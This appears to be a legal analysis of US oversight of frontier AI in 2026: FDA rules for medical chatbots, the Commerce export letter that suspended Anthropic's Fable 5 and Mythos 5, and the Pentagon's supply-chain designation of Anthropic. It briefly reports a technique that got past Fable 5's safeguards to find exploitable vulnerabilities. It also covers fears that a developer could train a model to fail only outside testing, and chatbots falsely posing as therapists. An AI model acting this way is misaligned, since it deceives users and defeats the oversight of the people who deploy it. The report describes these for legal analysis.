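The FDA could still choose to weaken its control over commercial tools. Congress lets it exempt types of moderate-risk devices from 510(k) filing after public notice. But an exempt tool would remain a device, and the agency could still order its recall.

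### A general chatbot that gives medical advice

If someone describes chest pains to a general chatbot and it suggests likely causes and a treatment, the 2016 exclusion for decision support does not protect the developer, because the user is a patient, not a health professional. The FDA's guidance says that software giving recommendations to patients will "meet the definition of a device".

For the FDA to regulate a chatbot as a medical device, the developer must intend it for diagnosis or treatment. The developer can argue that it sells a tool for writing, programming and general questions, and that its terms warn users not to rely on it for medical advice. The FDA would look for evidence to the contrary. A developer that hires doctors to improve its model's medical answers and advertises its scores on medical exams will find it harder to deny that intention.

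The laboratory ruling would help the chatbot's developer more than the maker of an image reader. A chatbot that discusses symptoms and recommends treatment does what a doctor does, and states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over products that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA may have encouraged this objection in its August 2026 paper by proposing a "competency-based assessment" of generative AI, inspired by doctors' exams and supervision, which makes the product sound more like a doctor than a machine.

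The FDA can reasonably reply that chatbots differ from laboratory tests, which trained staff carry out under a federal law written for laboratories. A chatbot is a mass-market product that answers without a professional involved, and no comparable federal law covers it.

Scale is the bigger problem for the agency. If answering health questions made the whole chatbot a device, the FDA would control when developers could release some of the most widely used software in the country. A court would probably treat that as a major question, as the Supreme Court did when the FDA claimed authority over tobacco under the same statute. The FDA could reduce the problem by regulating only the medical function, since the 2016 amendment treats a product's functions separately. The August paper also focuses on the medical product, and according to Covington, it makes clear that a device's manufacturer must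 evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model.

So far the FDA has not tried to regulate general chatbots. Its August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, ranks generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, but it does not settle which products are devices. The paper says that it is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition.

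The FDA would have much stronger legal grounds to regulate a chatbot whose seller promises to diagnose or treat an illness. It has admitted Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent on the phone, to a pilot programme that exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data. Few companies want to make such promises, though. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

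Device law therefore gives the FDA the least control over the products that many people use. At a meeting of its advisory committee in November 2025, experts worried about people turning to general chatbots for mental health support, and one said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Even if a chatbot clearly were a device, patients could not sue to enforce the act themselves. They could not make the FDA enforce it either, because *Heckler v. Chaney*, itself a case about the FDA, usually shields an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A patient harmed by a chatbot would have to sue the developer under state law.

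## The Commerce Department's order restricting Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable general chatbots. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was legal.

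### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

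Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, so the letter also covered foreign engineers in California, including Anthropic's own. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

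On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

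DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. The June letter covered only two models, but these terms also cover models Anthropic has not yet built.

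### Two accounts of the security flaw

Both sides agree that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that its findings reached the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an "urgent report" that prompted a scramble in the White House. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the discovery was.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when the company refused. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities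 of Mythos.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company later reported that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

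Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it tested, whereas the government has published no evidence. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic fixed the problem in two weeks, which suggests that the order achieved something but does not show that the flaw was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. If weaker models gave the same help, restricting one company's models did little to stop an attacker.

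### The authority cited in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which each needs a licence, so a company can look up whether its product needs one.

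An "is informed" letter lets BIS require one company to get a licence for a particular export without using the list. The requirement takes effect at once. The act expressly requires the department to maintain a process for informing people individually in this way, so the form of the remedy has a much clearer legal basis than the FTC's model deletion orders.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes before publishing a broader rule. BIS sent one to Nvidia in April 2025 about its H20 chip, then three months later promised to grant the licences. The letter to Anthropic was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

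The letter cites two legal provisions, and neither fits such a broad order well. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

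The government could answer that intelligence services hide their locations. Smugglers move chips to China through third countries, and a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account that appears to come from Canada. That risk justifies some control outside the listed countries. It is a weaker reason to bar Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whom the company has already identified and can supervise.

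The other provision is 50 U.S.C. 4817, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It lets the department impose interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required. But the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed this process before it restricted the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

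Kessler's answer is easier to defend for the regulation, which sets out no such process, than for section 4817. For a firmer legal basis, the department could have written a technical definition of the models it was worried about and added them to a temporary category that BIS keeps for new items, as Mayer Brown suggests for future cases. Other developers would then have known whether their own models were covered.

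### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. The act defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the domestic kind a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. For example, an American company exports a controlled chip design to China if it shows the design to a Chinese engineer in Texas.

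When a programmer in Canada asks Fable 5 to check some code, the request goes to a data centre and the reply comes back as text, but the model itself stays in the data centre. Whether anything controlled has crossed the border depends on what the government considers controlled.

| What the government controls | What the foreign user receives | Fit with export law | Who needs a licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
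| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | A working copy of the model | Good, because a copy is something a person can send or hand over | Foreign employees who handle the files, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy |
| Outputs | The text of an answer | Depends on whether the answer contains information needed for a controlled item | Foreign users who would receive such answers |
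| Remote access | The ability to ask questions | Poor, because BIS has treated remote use of software as a service | Every foreign user |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the government has a plausible case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that model weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would barely affect ordinary users. It would mainly keep Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some needed to fix the flaw, away from the model.

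His argument about outputs matters more in practice. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. BIS has controlled technology for developing "intrusion software" since 2022, so instructions for building a new hacking tool might well be technology, and sending them to someone abroad would be an export. To justify a ban on all access, the government would also argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which Rozenshtein considers a disputed question of fact. The rules on intrusion software also exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response, which cover much of what security professionals would ask a model to do.

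Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, reaches a less favourable conclusion. Rozenshtein was writing before the text of the letter became public. The letter names the two models, and identifies neither a dangerous kind of output nor the controlled items such output would help to build. The essay therefore asks whether access to a model releases the model, and finds several reasons to think not:

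- BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Seeing an item briefly or having potential access to its technology isn't enough. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, on which the industry has relied.
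- The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs.

The exclusion of object code also weakens the government's argument from distillation. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The government could argue that access therefore gives away the technology gradually. But a skilled engineer can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't treat handing over object code as a release.

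Distillation is still the government's best argument for controlling access, because the copying happens and produces a competing model. That argument would better justify limiting accounts that send millions of systematic queries than banning a Canadian programmer who asks forty questions a day.

The essay also raises an exception for software that a company has already made widely available. Claiming this exception could conflict with Anthropic's other argument, that users never received the model, because Anthropic would then not have published it. The company could still claim the exception for the model's answers.

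Rozenshtein's analysis and the Harvard essay are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein also finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He credits the government with a theory about dangerous outputs, but the Harvard essay argues that the department's letter doesn't use it. On the ordinary reading of the regulations, the letter probably went too far. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, argue more generally that rules made for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" fit poorly with systems that answer unlimited questions from people they can't identify.

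### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. Its sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 and lapsed in the Senate.

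Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment by legislators that BIS cannot currently treat remote access as an export, and Rozenshtein similarly says the House felt it needed to act. Courts are cautious about inferring from a bill that an agency lacks a power, because Congress sometimes passes a law merely to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is stronger evidence when read with the bureau's own opinions, since for years the agency and the House both assumed that remote access was outside the law.

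If the Senate passed the bill, BIS could control who uses a model without arguing that a prompt releases technology. It would still have to show that the model itself is an item subject to the rules.

### How little review export law allows

The government's reading was weak, but that might not have mattered in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to cancel an "is informed" letter on the grounds that the department gave no reasons or took no comments.

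The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to challengers, because the provision on which that decision rests does not apply. That leaves them only claims that the department acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

The federal appeals court in Washington applied this narrower review in 2022. The Commerce Department had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China, on a list of restricted firms over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not allow a listing for human rights reasons. The court refused to block the listing because the company could not show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared a similar claim in a nuclear waste case to a "Hail Mary pass", a long last throw in football that usually fails.

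A challenger to the Anthropic letter would have to show more than that another reading of the law was better than the department's. The strongest argument might be section 4817, if a judge read its requirement to identify a technology first as a clear command. The department would answer that it could rely on the military-intelligence rule alone. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that courts would reject the government's defence, given how much leeway they allow it on national security.

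Anthropic could have obtained fuller judicial review by disobeying the order. To convict the company, prosecutors would have had to prove that it exported something, and a judge would have interpreted "export" independently. But criminal penalties under the act reach 20 years in prison, so no sensible executive would take that risk.

The letter could also be challenged under the First Amendment. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court has demanded clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge when the government requires permission to speak. The letter set no standard for granting a licence and no deadline. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California struck down export licensing for encryption source code partly on such grounds, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed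 its rules. The argument would be strong if courts treated a model's answers as speech, but they have not settled that question.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

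In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, filed in the federal court in Washington, Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its output are "informational materials". Congress has protected such materials from sanctions since 1988, and section 4817 applies the same protection to controls on emerging technology. Legion could therefore cite a specific prohibition, as the narrow form of review requires. A judge would still have had to accept that a program that writes new text on request resembles the books and films Congress had in mind.

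The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a request to cancel an order that no longer exists, but Legion could have relied on *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and asked the Supreme Court to end his lawsuit. The justices unanimously refused because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Legion's situation was similar because Lutnick had an express right to reimpose the restrictions. But a customer that has its model back has little reason to pay for years of litigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits.

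### Whether the major questions doctrine would apply

The letter shut down products with hundreds of millions of users, made by a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion. A challenger would argue that this triggers the major questions doctrine. The government would answer that export control concerns foreign affairs. After *Learning Resources*, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might apply the doctrine in that field.

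An essay in Lawfare applies Gorsuch's approach to several powers that Congress has delegated, including civilian export controls. The first question is whether the president would have any constitutional authority over the subject without the statute. For ordinary exports he probably would not, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, just as it gives Congress the power over tariffs. The government would try to describe the letter as a defence against foreign military intelligence, where the president does have powers of his own, but the letter's effect on American users would make that description harder to accept.

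The usual warning signs are mixed. The 2018 act is recent and was written partly for emerging technologies, and BIS was working in its own field. But the bureau had never treated access to a model as an export, and three opinions it left on its website suggest that such access is not one.

Legion's best argument at the Supreme Court would have been the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release". The six justices who rejected the tariffs agreed on an ordinary reading in that case and might do so again. The argument would work only if the justices were willing to review the department's interpretation fully. A letter limited to users in the countries listed in the regulation would have been much easier for the government to defend, and Americans would have kept their access.

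### Earlier attempts to control frontier models

The Biden administration tried twice to give the Commerce Department a continuing role in advanced AI, both times through public rules. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that nearly all models at the time fell below. Companies would have had to describe how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from companies to assess whether industry can meet the country's defence needs.

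The proposal would have collected information from developers while leaving them free to release their models, so it was a modest use of the law. A challenger could still have argued that Congress had authorized surveys of suppliers, not permanent supervision of one industry. No court had to decide this, because President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day back in office and BIS never finalized the rule.

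The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited exports of advanced chips by country and, for the first time, put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list. It did not cover remote use of those models. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

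The Harvard essay treats the rule as repealed, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement. Chris McGuire likewise said on ChinaTalk that the government had earlier controls on exporting models and was choosing not to enforce them. An agency has to publish a formal repeal to remove a rule from its regulations, so if BIS never did, a later administration could revive the control on weights by announcing that it would enforce it again.

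### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter. It sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models, mainly for their hacking abilities. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* sets out how it is meant to work:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the criteria for review.
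2. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.
5. The developer may later release the model to the public, but the order sets no date or conditions for this.

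An earlier plan allowed 90 days, which the White House cut after companies objected. The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It could hardly have authorized one, because it cites no supporting statute.

Critics thought the letter to Anthropic contradicted that promise. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the letter the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. Legally, however, the disclaimer limits what officials can do under the order and does not take away powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department separately. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) likewise notes that the order gave the letter no legal basis, so the letter's legality depends on export law.

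### The staged release of GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, the day Lutnick restored some organizations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and the model became generally available.

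No statute or order required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the delay to voluntary agreements on testing that AI companies have signed with the government since 2024. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay to mean that the government had a new policy for the whole industry and had not simply singled out Anthropic.

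The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, makes the fullest case for that view. Conner, whose think tank often criticises the administration, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it, without a law from Congress. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president could use an unpublished process to favour friendly companies or to demand changes to what models say.

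The word "licensing" describes the companies' incentives well, but the arrangement lacks the protections of a licensing law. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows the criteria, gets a decision and can often appeal. A company that agrees to an informal request, even because it fears an "is informed" letter, has received no order to challenge, so the arrangement is hard to attack in court. It lasts only as long as officials keep asking and companies believe the threat, and a new administration could end it without repealing anything.

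The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, published on 13 October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A start-up that has not seen the framework cannot know whether it is supposed to give the NSA its next model for 30 days, and a British testing institute cannot know whether it will get the model.

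## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from defence work. The Pentagon made separate designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. A federal judge in San Francisco cancelled one in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

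### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

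Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say over its use of the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

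Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract.

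### What a designation does to a company

A designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of certain contracts, including as a subcontractor, without the usual process for barring a company from government work. It does not restrict what the company sells to anyone else. A defence contractor could not build Claude into a command system for the Pentagon, but it could still use Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Hegseth's post went much further, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized a ban on all business with Anthropic.

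The announcement still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

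### The two statutes

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code is a defence procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
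| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology in general |
| The risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may do such things, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | The exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
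| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | 30 days to respond, but in an urgent case the agency can act first and hear the company later |
| Where to sue | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both statutes require the agency to notify Congress. Under section 3252, the Pentagon must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

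Section 3252 also restricts court review when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare describes ways around this restriction, including reading it to bar review only of the decision to withhold information. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in San Francisco did not depend on this question, and the government had put its whole record on the public docket. A designation might be harder to challenge if a future secretary kept the reasons secret.

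### The San Francisco ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had violated section 3252 as well as the Constitution.

She read the statute's words "adversary", "sabotage" and "maliciously" as describing covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon argued that a supplier this resistant might turn to sabotage, and Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

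As a fallback, the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed from them in its public disagreement with the Pentagon. She also found procedural failures. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered a milder measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

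The First Amendment claim required Anthropic to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Michael's memo made that difficult to prove, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

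The government's best answer was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance. The evidence is less one-sided than she suggests, since the Pentagon began demanding "all lawful uses" only in late 2025, and that new policy could explain why it came to see the restrictions as a risk. But this would help the government only with the First Amendment claim, because Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon label a company an adversary for rejecting a contract.

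Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

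Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it the reasons or a chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access in a letter.

### The Washington ruling

The appeals court was more cautious, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify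 the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, two to one, on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind the statute covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

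This reasoning does not depend on the remote-access claim that failed in San Francisco. Anthropic cannot control a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, but it decides how to train the next model. 杨 reports in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic acted without bad motives, because section 4713 does not require bad motives.

Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to select targets without a human's approval, and told the Pentagon so. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, this would not be sabotage by an adversary. Under section 4713, the Pentagon could say that Anthropic had manipulated the product's design to deny it a function. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could turn ordinary safety training into grounds for exclusion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association,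 a trade group, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed about whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. There is a respectable argument that it does not. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. On that reading, manipulation would have to resemble tampering, and a refusal that the developer discloses would not count.

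### Deference on security facts

Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what "supply chain risk" means. They still tend to defer to the executive branch's predictions about national security, so the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on whether the dispute is about the law or the prediction.

The rulings differ largely because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an adversary and something like sabotage, so Lin could hold that open disagreement over a contract falls outside the definition. She said she would have reached the same result with "maximum deference" to the Pentagon, because it had given no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. Section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone, and the majority read it broadly. The judges then had to decide only whether Anthropic might one day engage in manipulation, and they were willing to accept a reasonable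 fear that it might.

The fear has some basis, because testers cannot try every possible prompt, and a developer could in principle train a model to fail only in situations that the tests do not reproduce. But the same is true of any model whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining ground for the designation was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which it first recorded as a supply-chain concern after the quarrel became public. If a court accepts such distrust as a security fact, it has very little left to review.

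### What the constitutional claims added

Anthropic would have won against the section 3252 designation without its constitutional claims. It needed them against the president's order to all federal agencies, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president and Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Her findings on free speech and due process made it unlawful for agencies such as the Treasury to carry out the order.

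Constitutional protection is also broader than a ruling on one statute. If the Pentagon loses under section 3252, it can turn to section 4713, as it had already done here, but no procurement statute can justify a designation meant to punish speech.

But the appeals court also considered constitutional claims and found no violation. The courts probably differed partly because the measures before them differed in scope. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor, neither of which had an evident connection to the security of military systems. The Washington court was judging an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which a security reason is much more believable. The government might therefore have done better in San Francisco if Trump and Hegseth had posted nothing and left the designation to the lawyers.

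### The rehearing request

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

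A recent decision of the same court may help Anthropic's argument about notice. In August it held that the Pentagon should have shown its unclassified evidence to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, and let the company reply before keeping it on a list of Chinese military companies. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure. Anthropic could win the same way and remain excluded, particularly since the Pentagon has already reconsidered its case once and reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Only a ruling on the definition or on retaliation would be likely to end the designation.

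Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not yet decided whether to take it when he wrote on 20 November.

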